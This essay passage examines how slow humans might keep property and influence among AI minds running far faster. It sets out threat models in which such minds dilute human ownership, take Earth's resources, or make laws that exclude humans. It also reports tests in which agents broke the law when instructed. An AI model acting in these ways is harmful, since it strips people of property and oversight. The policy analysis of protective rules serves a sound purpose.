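The essay also suggests that people could deal with the problems as they appear, since gradual change would give them time to understand it. But change that is gradual for fast minds could be quick for people. If those minds ran at 1,000 times human speed, a decline that felt to them like fifty years would take about eighteen days, and the teacher might get one bank statement in that time. People would have longer if each step had to wait for someone to build a power station.

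The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he complains that Kulveit and his co-authors describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as if societies slid towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He also doubts that the loss of influence would be global, because institutions differ so much between countries. The European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, might cope better than the United States.

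Resistance has sometimes worked. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who wrote the standard history of the Swing Riots, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. But the farmers lived among the labourers and needed them at harvest, and the film studios needed scripts. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, people would lose this leverage just when they most needed it. Jedlička also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies to defend them, so slow people might not all be on the same side. His examples give good reason to expect resistance while employers still need people, but much less reason to expect it later.

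Rich democracies already spend a great deal on people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do well partly because they vote and partly because the workers who pay for them expect to grow old. This suggests that votes can protect people whose labour has no value, at least when the majority expects to be in their position one day. Hanson's ems might expect to slow down when they retire, but an AI agent would have no reason to expect to become a slow human.

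### Owners who cannot follow their capital

Suppose that the government stays friendly and the courts enforce every title. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose argument Kulveit and colleagues cite, thinks that slow owners would lose control of the economy anyway. His example is the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics, and the new factories and railways needed huge investments that they were well placed to make. Industrialists overtook them all the same. Millidge thinks slow people would lose their position in much the same way:

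1. The most valuable kind of capital changes. Land gives way to factories, and factories might give way to things nobody owns yet.
2. Owners can't simply buy a share of everything, because the fastest-growing firms are new and often private, and may grow on their own profits without needing outside investors.
3. Owners don't know what their property is worth to the people who use it. A landlord who understood farming could charge a farmer nearly all he could afford, but had no idea what a mill owner would pay for the same field. The user keeps the difference and invests it.
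4. These losses compound until the original owners hold a small part of the total.
5. Managers make the real decisions long before that, because they know the business and the owners don't.

Even small losses add up quickly in a fast society. If owners lose a fixed fraction of their share in each round of investment, then:

share left after n rounds = (1 − fraction lost per round)^n

If slow people lose 1% of their share each round, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. If a round takes ten years as fast minds experience it, and they think 1,000 times faster than humans, 69 rounds take about eight months. Slow people could still be richer by then. If the economy doubled every month, it would have grown about 300-fold, and half their original share would make them about 150 times richer. Millidge expects people to live better for a long time while they lose their power over what the economy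 produces.

The last of his steps may be the most dangerous for a small investor. Suppose the teacher owns shares in a company whose fast managers pay themselves a bonus each subjective year in new shares, equal to 0.1% of the total. They award it a thousand times between one annual meeting and the next. The teacher still has all her shares, but her stake in the company has fallen by 63%.

The history is less clear than Millidge's argument suggests. Britain's aristocrats also lost power and wealth because other people got the vote, cheap American grain drove down farm rents, and the state taxed large inheritances. Some families stayed rich. The Grosvenors, who owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, are still among the richest families in the country. They didn't have to understand steam engines, because their land gained value as London grew around it. Slow people might do as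 well if they owned the land or energy that fast minds needed, and they could learn its value by taking bids from several firms. The law could also limit how many shares a company may issue each calendar year, though managers who experience a thousand years between annual meetings would have plenty of time to look for a way round the limit.

Software companies already have trouble reviewing code as fast as AI writes it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one company over time under a "2x mandate". If programmers can check 100 changes a day and AI writes 120, 2,000 changes will be waiting for review after 100 working days. A company in this position can hold new code until someone has read it, which keeps people in control but wastes much of the AI's speed, or it can use code that nobody has read.

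We can't tell from one company which of these most companies would choose, let alone whether citizens could keep track of a whole economy. An employer can reject code, hire more reviewers or switch the AI off, but the teacher can't do any of these things to the company whose shares she owns. The AI in the study also wasn't competing with its reviewers for land and electricity.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

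Fast minds might also leave slow people with nothing because they don't care about them. Optimists often reply that the solar system is so large that nobody would need to touch the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who wrote with Bostrom about subjective time, answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines that superintelligent machines surround the Sun with solar collectors and could leave a gap so that light still reaches us. The gap would cost them the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth:

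(Earth's radius ÷ twice its distance from the Sun)² = (6,371 km ÷ 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

When Yudkowsky wrote, the French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of that is $77. Expecting the machines to spare the Earth because they would give up so little is like expecting Arnault to send you $77 because he would hardly miss it. He won't, and the machines likewise wouldn't give up even that little light if they didn't value what it preserved. Offering to trade for the light wouldn't help either, unless we could use it to make something the machines valued more than what they could make with it themselves.

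This is a sound answer to people who rely on the size of the solar system alone. But it leaves open whether the machines would care about us slightly, and slight concern might be enough when we need so little. Arnault does give money away. One of Yudkowsky's readers put his donations at around $100 million, a share of his wealth more than a million times larger than the share of the machines' resources needed to leave us our sunlight. Another reader thought our request would be easier to grant than a request for a gift, because we would only be asking to keep something we already have. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligent machines might well care about people a little.

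Not every fast mind would have to care about slow people. If one in a hundred spent a millionth of its income on them, the combined spending would be a hundred-millionth of all fast minds' income, about 22 times the price of the light. Those minds could buy the light from the others at the market rate, if the others would sell.

However, the Earth is worth much more than its sunlight. A third reader observed that a machine willing to pay one dollar for our survival would not give up the chance to take the planet apart. The Earth contains about half of the rock and metal in the four inner planets and about 0.2% of the mass of all the planets. The same share of Arnault's fortune is $340 million. To spare the Earth, fast minds that wanted building materials would have to care about slow people much more than the sunlight calculation suggests.

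Fast minds could also keep us alive somewhere else using much less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, not counting the energy lost in growing their food. On Arnault's scale, that is less than a tenth of a cent. A fast mind that cared about us only slightly might therefore move everyone into small, well-run habitats and take the Earth. Several of Yudkowsky's readers worried about this kind of care, which would treat people more like pets than owners. It could well be enough to keep slow people alive, but it would give them little reason to expect to keep their houses.

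### A law for fast minds only

Hanson, Salib and Goldstein hope that fast minds will respect slow people's property because fast minds will need law too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that fast minds could have laws among themselves that don't protect humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that humans never respected the property rights of the dodo. They argue that two AIs could agree not to touch each other's belongings without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans.

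The usual objection is that an AI which robbed humans would frighten its trading partners. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would hear about it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. Then they wouldn't have to rely on how an AI treated humans to predict how it would treat other AIs. Humans couldn't take part in such arrangements, because they couldn't tell an honest design from a dishonest one.

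The Cherokee Nation is a closer comparison than the dodo or the hen, because it had rights that the more powerful side's own courts recognized and could object when that side broke its promises. It had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and a newspaper. After Georgia claimed authority over Cherokee land, the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) that the state's laws had no force there. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to uphold it. The state gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty giving up the whole territory, though they had no authority to do so, and the Senate ratified it by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 people from their homes, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

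The lottery winners don't seem to have worried that Georgia would take their farms next. They bought and sold their plots under ordinary property law, which kept working for them. The state had chosen whose land to take by race, and everyone knew which group they belonged to. This example supports Yudkowsky and Soares, and it is a worse precedent for slow people than the dodo, because the Cherokees had won in the Supreme Court.

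Even so, the line Georgia drew between whites and Cherokees also harmed Worcester, a white missionary whom the state sentenced to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokees without a licence. Fast minds would find it harder to separate themselves cleanly from slow humans if many fast minds had slow relatives or had once been slow.

### Rules made before they are needed

If people can see these dangers coming, they can change their institutions first. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AIs make, requiring human oversight of some of them, taxing the income that AI generates, and making democratic procedures faster. They don't claim this would be enough, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. The more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get round it, and a country that gives up growth to protect its people may fall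 behind one that doesn't.

The case for acting early is that people still have bargaining power. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should pass token taxes before they lose their reasons to look after their citizens. A tax would not by itself ensure that citizens are looked after, since a later government could stop distributing the revenue. Slow people would also need some way to block changes to the rules that protect them.

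The people of Åland have had special legal rights for about a century. These Swedish-speaking islands belong to Finland and have about 30,000 inhabitants, around half a percent of the country's population. After the Russian Empire collapsed, most islanders wanted to join Sweden. In 1921 the League of Nations gave the islands to Finland, which promised in return to protect the islanders' language and their ownership of the land. People from elsewhere still need the local government's permission to buy most land there, and the Finnish parliament can't change the law on self-government unless the islands' own parliament agrees. The islanders could never have defended these rights by force, but Finland has respected them through a world war and several changes of constitution.

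Åland had advantages that slow people might lack. Sweden took an interest in the islanders, and Finns lived no faster than they did, so a veto that took a few months to use was a minor nuisance. A month's wait for a slow parliament's answer would be 82 years for fast minds, who would be strongly tempted to abolish the veto. But Finland made its promises when it still wanted undisputed possession of the islands in return. Slow people would have to ask for similar promises while governments and companies still needed their work, their votes or their consent.

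## How existing law protects slower parties from faster ones

Lawmakers have tried to protect the slower side where pedestrians share streets with cars, where pension funds share markets with computers that trade in millionths of a second, and where a few communities live beside a modern economy they don't want to join. The results give some idea of which rules might help slow people and who would have to enforce them.

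### How American pedestrians lost the street

In 1900 American city streets were open to anyone who didn't endanger or obstruct others, and children played in them. The historian Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) describes how motorists took them over. At first the law favoured people on foot. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles an hour, which cancelled most of a car's advantage over a horse. Judges usually defended the right to walk in the roadway, and juries tended to make the driver pay, whoever had caused the accident.

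The police could hardly enforce such low limits, though, and traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929. About three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians. Half of those pedestrians were under sixteen, according to *The Modern Moloch*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible.

In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a device that shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Local motoring businesses paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by about seven to one.

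Norton thinks this fight taught the motor industry that it had to change people's minds about what streets were for. One of its best tools was the word "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin, and motoring groups applied the insult to anyone who crossed away from a corner. Boy Scouts handed out cards explaining the offence. At a safety parade in New York, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker. The manufacturers' trade association sent newspapers blank accident forms to fill in, and sent back its own statistics on who was to blame. Its spokesman had announced that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault before the first forms came back.

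The law changed after the publicity had begun to work. In January 1925 Los Angeles introduced fines for jaywalking, under an ordinance drafted for a commission dominated by motoring groups. Cities across the country copied it. In return, drivers had to stop for pedestrians who raised a hand at downtown crossings without signals. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that no pedestrian believed the cars would stop, so nobody had been hurt using this right.

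Slow people could easily end up with rights they are too slow to use, such as a small saver's right to comment on forty rule changes in a month. Pedestrians have still not recovered the streets they lost to cars. In 2023 California stopped fining people for crossing safely mid-block, and New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024, but by then both had spent a century building streets for cars.

The comparison with fast minds is weaker in other ways. Many of the Cincinnati voters who rejected the speed limiter had a car or hoped to buy one, while people who refuse to speed up do not hope to become fast. Every driver also becomes a pedestrian after parking. A car in town is only about ten times as fast as a pedestrian, and its driver thinks no faster than the pedestrian does. Pedestrians had about twenty years to organise, and their opponents needed just as long. A mind running at 1,000 times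 human speed could fit twenty years of campaigning into about a week.

### Making the driver bear the risk

In January 2022 the British government added a different principle to *The Highway Code*, the official rules for road users in England, Scotland and Wales. Under Rule H1, people in charge of the vehicles that can do the most harm have the greatest responsibility to reduce danger to others. A lorry driver therefore owes more care than a cyclist, and a cyclist owes care to pedestrians. Rule H2 adds that drivers turning at a junction should give way to anyone crossing, or waiting to cross, the road they are turning into.

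A driver who breaks a *Highway Code* rule that says "must" commits a crime. Ignoring a rule that says "should" is not a crime in itself, although a court may use it as evidence of who was liable for an accident. Walking and cycling charities had campaigned for the change, and most of the 20,000 or so people and organisations who answered a public consultation supported it, according to the government's summary of the new *Code*.

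*Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions* (Poulter, O'Toole and Christie, 2026) reports that only 31% of drivers observed turning into side roads at London junctions complied with Rule H2. In the same study, 584 drivers looked at photographs of junctions and said what they would do. Those who knew the rule were more likely to say they would give way, but this may be because careful drivers are more likely to learn the rules. Transport Scotland also reports that drivers seldom apply the rule at side roads. In a motoring survey described in Road Safety GB's *Highway Code changes "only as good as a universal understanding of them"* (2024), 18% of drivers thought the changes had made pedestrians safer, and 51% weren't sure they had made any difference.

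Under Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, the owner of a motor vehicle that hits a pedestrian or cyclist is liable for damages by default, whoever was at fault. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV says this is because people outside a car are much more likely to be seriously injured. The owner can avoid liability only by proving force majeure, roughly that the driver did nothing wrong and couldn't have been expected to allow for the victim's mistake.

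Dutch courts have set a minimum share of the damage that the driver must pay. According to MoBikeFed's *Fault for traffic accidents in the Netherlands* (2006), the driver is liable for all of the damage if the victim is under 14, and for half if the victim is older, with the other half depending on the circumstances. Suppose a 30-year-old cyclist rides through a red light, a speeding car hits her, and she loses €20,000. If a judge finds her 70% responsible, she would get €6,000 without the minimum, but the minimum raises it to €10,000. If she were thirteen, she would get the full €20,000. The Dutch cyclists' union's guide, *Spoorboekje 185 WVW* (Fietsersbond, 2019), explains that even force majeure doesn't free the driver from paying for a child. The main exception is for a child whose conduct was intentional or close to it.

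The motorist also has to produce the evidence that the victim was at fault. The same rule would help slow people a great deal, because a fast firm could generate more records in an afternoon than a customer could read in a lifetime. The fixed minimum would help even more, because nobody has to read anything to apply it.

According to the insurers' version of the guide, Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Spoorboekje artikel 185* (2013), only the person who was hurt benefits from the 50% and 100% rules. A body that has paid the victim and sues the motorist to recover the money cannot use them. This limit is also worth copying, because without one like it, fast firms could buy up slow people's claims and use those people's protections against one another.

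The Dutch rule reliably gets money to injured people, but it is hard to tell whether it makes anyone safer. Motorists must carry insurance, so they rarely pay directly. *Fewer traffic accidents overall, but more involving pedestrians and cyclists* (NL Times, 2025) reports that nearly 2,300 pedestrians were casualties on Dutch roads in 2024, about 600 more than the year before. These are raw counts, and the country also has separate cycle paths and many low speed limits, so the figures for any year are weak evidence about the effect of liability.

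Liability for road collisions works because a collision is easy to recognise. It happens in one place, to one body, and the car has a number plate. When rising rents force a retired teacher out of her flat, there is no collision and no single person who caused the rise. Liability doesn't require a human driver, though. Under *The Highway Code*, the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car isn't responsible for how it drives while it is in control, and a British law of 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim instead. Governments could require fast minds to carry insurance in the same way.

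### What a stale price costs

Suppose a dealer offers to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01 each and to buy 1,000 at £9.99. If the shares are worth £10, she makes a penny a share, or £10, whenever somebody accepts either offer in full. Then news raises their value to £10.06. Her message withdrawing the offer to sell takes 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) to reach the exchange. A faster trader sees the same news and sends an order to buy, which takes 90 microseconds. The exchange handles messages in the order they arrive, so the faster trader gets £10,060 worth of shares for £10,010, and the dealer loses £50.

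Economists call this latency arbitrage. The fast trader hasn't discovered anything new. If this happens on one trade in twenty, the dealer loses £50 for every 19 ordinary trades. To recover it, she has to charge the investors in those 19 trades about a quarter of a penny more per share, including investors who have never heard of the race.

NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* explains that fast firms place their computers inside the exchange's data centre and pay for early access to prices. The cost of this racing was hard to measure, it says, because ordinary market data record completed trades but not the orders and cancellations that arrived too late, so researchers could see only who won each race.

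Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured races between high-speed traders using the London Stock Exchange's complete record of messages, including failed ones, which the British financial regulator had the power to demand. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index of large companies, typically lasting 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 20% of all trading by value, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

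Each race was worth only about half the smallest possible price move. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that together the races act like a 0.005% tax on trading, or 50p on a £10,000 purchase. That comes to around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, a summary by the broker Lime, gives a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Eliminating the races would make trading about 17% cheaper for investors.

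Even an enormous gap in speed costs an ordinary saver very little when she trades shares. A faster trader can profit only from a small error in the price, and a saver who keeps her shares for thirty years faces that risk only twice, when she buys and when she sells. She would lose far more if someone could use their speed to change who owned the shares.

### Delays and batches

The American exchange IEX protects slower traders by delaying every incoming order by 350 microseconds, the time it takes to travel through about 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable and the rest of the route. IEX receives price changes from other exchanges faster than that, so if a customer has asked it to keep her offer in line with the market, it can raise her price from £10.01 to £10.06 while a fast trader's order is still in the cable.

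Brad Katsuyama founded IEX with several colleagues after watching prices move away from him as a trader at a Canadian bank. Rival exchanges and a large trading firm opposed its application to become a full exchange, partly because IEX delays orders and American rules required that traders be able to reach a quoted price immediately. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, approved the application in 2016 because it decided that a delay of less than a thousandth of a second was too short to matter. IEX still handles only a few per cent of American share trading, so investors have mostly not chosen to move to the slower market.

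The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that exchanges create the problem by handling orders one at a time. Suppose ten firms are equally fast and one of them has an offer at an outdated price. It races to cancel while the other nine race to buy, so it loses nine times out of ten. Faster equipment can't fix this, because the other nine will buy it too.

They proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. This would protect the dealer in two ways. Being 10 microseconds slower than her rivals would matter only if the news came in the last 10 microseconds of a batch, which would happen about one time in 10,000. If her stale offer did get into the auction, the fast traders would have to outbid one another for her shares, which would push the price up towards £10.06.

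The IEX delay would do almost nothing for a human at a keyboard. It lasts about a thousandth as long as a blink, so it protects slow computers from fast ones. Batch auctions would have to be very long to help her. If she needs twenty minutes to react to news and a fast mind needs about one second, the exchange would have to hold each batch open for three hours and twenty minutes to limit her exposure to faster traders to a tenth of the time. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as a 139-day wait for each price.

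But the second protection doesn't depend on how slow she is. Even if she were asleep when the news broke, rival bidders would still have to pay her roughly what her shares were worth. Waiting a tenth of a second would feel like less than two minutes to the fast minds, a very small burden for protecting someone. The protection works only for things that many bidders want and value alike, such as shares or standard plots of land, and only if the bidders don't collude.

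Exchanges have shown little interest in matching orders in batches throughout the day. Most hold batch auctions at the start and end of the day, but Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to batch orders all day, switched to continuous trading in 2020. Exchanges make money by selling faster access, so someone else would probably have to force them to stop.

### Peoples who live apart

Brazil protects isolated Indigenous groups by keeping everyone else away from them. People in these groups think as fast as anyone else, but their position resembles that of slow humans because the society around them changes much faster than theirs, has far more power, and wants their land.

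Until 1987 Funai, Brazil's agency for Indigenous affairs, sent expeditions to make contact with isolated peoples, often to clear the way for a road. One expedition reached the Panará in 1973, and within two years disease had killed most of them, leaving 79 alive. By 1987 Funai's field agents had seen enough such deaths to persuade the agency to stop. Under the present policy, outsiders may not start contact except in an emergency, and Funai tries to keep loggers, miners and missionaries off the land. Isolated people can still approach outsiders if they want to. A group in the state of Acre did so in 2014, caught influenza, and recovered with the help of a government medical team.

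In the Brazilian state of Rondônia, one man lived alone for about 26 years after settlers killed the rest of his people. Nobody learned his name or language. Agents from Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, left him tools and seeds, which he mostly ignored, and they took this as a sign that he wanted them to stay away. The agency closed about 8,000 hectares of forest to everyone else for his sake. Gunmen still attacked him in 2009, but the closure lasted until he died in 2022.

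Other breaches have been worse. By 2022 roughly 20,000 illegal gold miners were working in the territory of the Yanomami, where at least one isolated group lives. In 2020 President Jair Bolsonaro's government put a former missionary in charge of Funai's department for isolated peoples. In June 2022 men involved in illegal fishing murdered Bruno Pereira, a former head of that department, and the journalist Dom Phillips near the Javari Valley reserve. Brazil's Supreme Court ordered the government to protect isolated peoples during the Covid pandemic, but officials were slow to comply.

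Nobody can measure the policy's effect well because it forbids anyone to go and count the people it protects, but the deaths that followed earlier contacts are strong evidence that it saves lives. It is a limited model for protecting slow people because isolated groups grow, hunt and gather what they need, whereas a retired teacher relies on a bank, a pharmacy and a power station. Fast minds might own all three, and keeping them away from her would then cut her off from her pension.

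### The Amish exemption

The Amish, a Christian group who reject cars and most other modern technology, live apart from their neighbours but trade with them. In the 1960s, three Amish and Mennonite fathers in Wisconsin took their children out of school after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15, although state law required attendance until 16. A county court fined them five dollars each. The Amish generally refuse to go to court, so a committee of sympathetic outsiders organised their defence, and the case reached the US Supreme Court.

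In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Amish fathers who had refused to send their children to high school. Chief Justice Burger wrote that modern society subjected the Amish to a "hydraulic insistence on conformity", and that high school might destroy their community by drawing teenagers away from it at a crucial age. In his view, Wisconsin had not shown that a year or two of extra schooling would do enough good to justify that risk. The Amish population of North America has since grown to more than 400,000, mainly because the Amish have large families and most of their children stay in the community.

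Burger kept the exemption narrow. It protects a religious way of life, and he said that someone who rejected modern values for personal or philosophical reasons, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would have no such claim. The Amish also had three centuries of practice and a record of supporting themselves, which he thought few other groups could match. A community that refused to speed up would have no long record of refusing, because speeding up would only recently have become possible. Some of its members would have religious reasons, but if a woman refused a brain scan because she thought the copy wouldn't be her, her objection would look more philosophical, like Thoreau's.

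The exemption also placed little burden on the state. Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, said he would have seen the case very differently if the Amish had refused all schooling. Wisconsin had only 256 school-age Amish children, and the dispute concerned only their last year or two of school. The courts of fast minds might weigh the interests differently if those minds had to wait several lifetimes for every slow community to vote.

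Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had weighed the parents' freedom against the state's interests and left out the children. A child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer", he wrote, and would have to break with the Amish to do it. Only one of the three children in the case, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she shared her parents' objection to high school. Douglas accepted her father's exemption but wanted the lower courts to hear the other two children before deciding their parents' claims. The majority answered that nobody had claimed the children disagreed with their parents.

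Douglas's worry applies with some force to a fourteen-year-old girl who wants to speed up but whose parents refuse. If she has to wait until she is eighteen, friends who went ahead at 1,000 times human speed will have lived 4,000 years without her. But once she reached the same speed, she could easily catch up on her education, completing four years of high school in about a day and a half. An Amish teenager who leaves at eighteen can't make up missed schooling that quickly.

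An Amish girl who goes to high school can come home afterwards, but a girl whose brain has been destructively scanned can't return to ordinary life in the same body. White wanted the state to prepare children for whatever life they might later choose. For slow children, that favours delaying the scan, provided there will still be land and energy for them when they grow up. It would make sense to hear the girl's views at fourteen, as Douglas wanted, and to let her make the irreversible choice at eighteen.

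### Four protective devices

Four devices do most of the work in these cases, and they would cost fast minds very different amounts.

Dutch traffic liability law puts the greater duty on the faster party. Under a similar rule, a fast firm would have to pay for a slow customer's loss unless it could prove it had done nothing wrong, and it would owe her a fixed share even if she had been careless. The firm wouldn't have to slow down. But unlike a driver, who can't keep pedestrians out of town, a firm could refuse slow customers, so the rule would need to include a duty to serve them.

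Of the four, a common pace burdens the faster party most. Cincinnati's speed limiter would have imposed one, and a batch auction does so for a tenth of a second at a time. On a Dutch *woonerf*, a kind of residential street, people may walk and play across the whole width of the road, and cars must keep to about walking pace. A driver who covers the last hundred metres at 15 kilometres an hour instead of 50 loses about 17 seconds. For a mind that runs at 1,000 times human speed, an hour at human pace would be like six weeks. Fast minds might accept this for a few decisions that slow people must not miss, such as changes to property law, but probably not for everyday business.

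Fast parties kept out of some territory lose only what they could have done there, however fast they are. In Streetsblog USA's *Slow Transportation Should Be a Human Right* (2022), the journalist Kea Wilson asks for a similar separation on the roads, with high-speed vehicles kept well away from people moving slowly. She happily walks an hour to meet friends at a bar eight minutes away by car, but she distinguishes that chosen slowness from waiting an hour for a bus that never comes.

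The danger is that the faster parties will decide where the boundary goes. In Los Angeles, the motorists' club proposed pedestrian tunnels near schools, and voters agreed to pay for them. Norton points out that the tunnels protected children but also sped up the traffic above and spread the idea that pedestrians didn't belong on the street. Drivers ended up with most of a street that everyone had once shared, leaving pedestrians the pavement and the crossings. Slow people could likewise lose most of what they had through a series of well-meant offers to build them safe places.

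The simplest protection is a rule that silence never counts as consent. Brazil's policy treats a people's isolation as a refusal of contact, even though nobody has asked them. English contract law reached a similar rule in *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862). Paul Felthouse wrote to his nephew that if he heard no more, he would consider the nephew's horse his for £30 15s. The nephew didn't reply, and an auctioneer sold the horse to someone else by mistake. The court held that the uncle had never owned it, because he had no right to treat his nephew's failure to refuse as acceptance. For a similar reason, British consumers may keep goods sent to them that they didn't order.

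If the law doesn't treat silence as acceptance, a storage firm would gain nothing by sending a slow customer a thousand letters about new terms. She could ignore them all and keep her old contract. The firm wouldn't have to wait for her either, since it could do business with others in the meantime. But the rule protects her only where others need her agreement. Nobody needs a tenant's consent to outbid her for a flat, and an exchange that can change its rules without its members' consent can do so whether or not they respond.

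### Who had the power

Each of these protections relies on people with power over the faster party. A police officer on foot can fine a driver who was going ten times as fast, because the driver has money and a licence to lose. The Securities and Exchange Commission can shut an exchange whose computers react many thousands of times faster than the Commission's staff. These officials can act slowly because the people they regulate are slow too. A trading firm's computers may act in microseconds, but its directors need months to move the business abroad, and they can go to prison.

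Fast minds would not have that weakness. If a slow court set a hearing six months ahead, a firm of minds running at 1,000 times human speed would have the equivalent of 500 years to hide its assets or find another court. The cases are therefore good evidence of which rules would help slow people if enforced, but they give little reason to think anyone could enforce them.

Having power at the start may not be enough to protect slower parties. In 1920 American pedestrians were a majority, and most judges and juries were on their side. They kept their votes but lost their rights in the street because the car lobby was better organised, made them look ridiculous, and offered many of them a car. Slow people who control the courts and the police today could also give up a good deal gradually, by accepting one convenience after another.

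Isolated peoples in Brazil are closest to the position slow humans would be in if fast minds held all the power. They have no votes and produce nothing the government needs. Their protection depends on members of the stronger society who think it wrong to take their land, and who have kept the no-contact policy going since 1987 under friendly and hostile governments. This is encouraging evidence that powerful people sometimes restrain themselves for people who can't reward them. But agents of Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, have had to win the argument for the policy again with each new president, and minds running at 1,000 times human speed would live through the nearly four decades since 1987 in two weeks.

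## Whether fast agents can be made to act for slow people

A slow court can hardly catch a firm breaking the law when the firm has the equivalent of 500 years to prepare for each hearing. It might not need to if the firm's own agents refused to break it. Slow people could also have their own fast agents, or fast minds might hold back out of caution. Each of these would shift some of the work from slow officials to fast agents, so slow people would need a way to tell whether they could trust those agents.

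### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Suppose a developer wants the retired teacher's cottage and tells his AI agent to get it. The agent could make her an offer or forge her signature on the transfer. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and others, calls an agent that would forge the signature an "AI henchman". It is loyal to the person it works for and breaks the law whenever that person would gain. It may obey most laws, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but only to keep that person out of trouble. A law-following agent is also loyal, but it refuses to forge the signature even if nobody would find out.

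O'Keefe and his co-authors want agents to give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, rather than obey every law perfectly, and they leave the exact list open. Slow people would want a longer list. For example, one of the four protective devices in existing law, the rule that silence never counts as consent, belongs partly to contract law, so an agent that followed only the core laws might ignore it.

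*Law-Following AI* argues that the case for law-following agents is strongest in government. In one of its examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by faking a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. American law lets the prisoner sue a human warden, but he could not sue if an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, because the statute only covers wrongs by a "person", and the state itself may be immune. The paper therefore proposes that agents should have to show that they follow the law before governments may use them in such roles.

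Testing agents before they are deployed would suit slow people, because an examiner can spend six months on an agent that isn't running yet. Courts could also cancel some of what an agent had already done. The article suggests that a person could escape a bad contract if an AI henchman had induced her to sign it, and that official acts could be void if the agent performing them had not been shown to be law-following. A judge working at human speed could apply either rule months later.

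The law currently places no duties on AI agents. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) compares telling them to follow the law to telling cows to follow it. O'Keefe and his co-authors would give AI agents duties without giving them rights. Salib and Goldstein's proposal for property and contract rights would be compatible with this but isn't part of it.

### How agents behave when told to break the law

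The Aithos Foundation, which studies how AI systems make decisions, has tested agents in simulated businesses whose instructions would require them to break European law. In one scenario, an agent is told to sell a premium package and gets a chance to exploit an elderly customer's confusion. According to *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a 2026 post, the agents complied with the law in 31% of runs on average. When the testers also gave them the text of the law, an instruction to obey it, and examples of breaches to avoid, the average rose to 44%. The best model reached about 70%.

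One reader complained that the title suggests the agents broke the law on their own, although someone had ordered the illegal act. That is fair, but a law-following agent should refuse such orders. The scenarios were designed to tempt the agents, so the figures are weak evidence of how often agents break the law in ordinary work. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) likewise found that agents tend to put finishing a task before staying within the law.

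The Aithos tests give some reason for hope too. AI judges found that Claude Opus 4.8 broke its own maker's usage policy in only 2% of runs, while Grok 4.3 did so in 79%. A gap that large suggests developers can do a lot to make agents refuse, though it doesn't show that a much faster and more capable agent would refuse as reliably.

### When the law itself changes in a minute

An agent that reliably follows the law protects slow people only as well as the law does. Suppose that at nine o'clock the law forbids laying a cable through a garden without the owner's consent. An assembly of minds running at 1,000 times human speed debates the rule for what feels like 17 hours and repeals it at one minute past nine. A law-abiding agent can start digging up the teacher's garden at two minutes past without breaking any law.

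The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to help make law as well as obey it. They would use contracts and courts for their own ends, and write, interpret and enforce rules. Some of this has begun. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written, and some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions.

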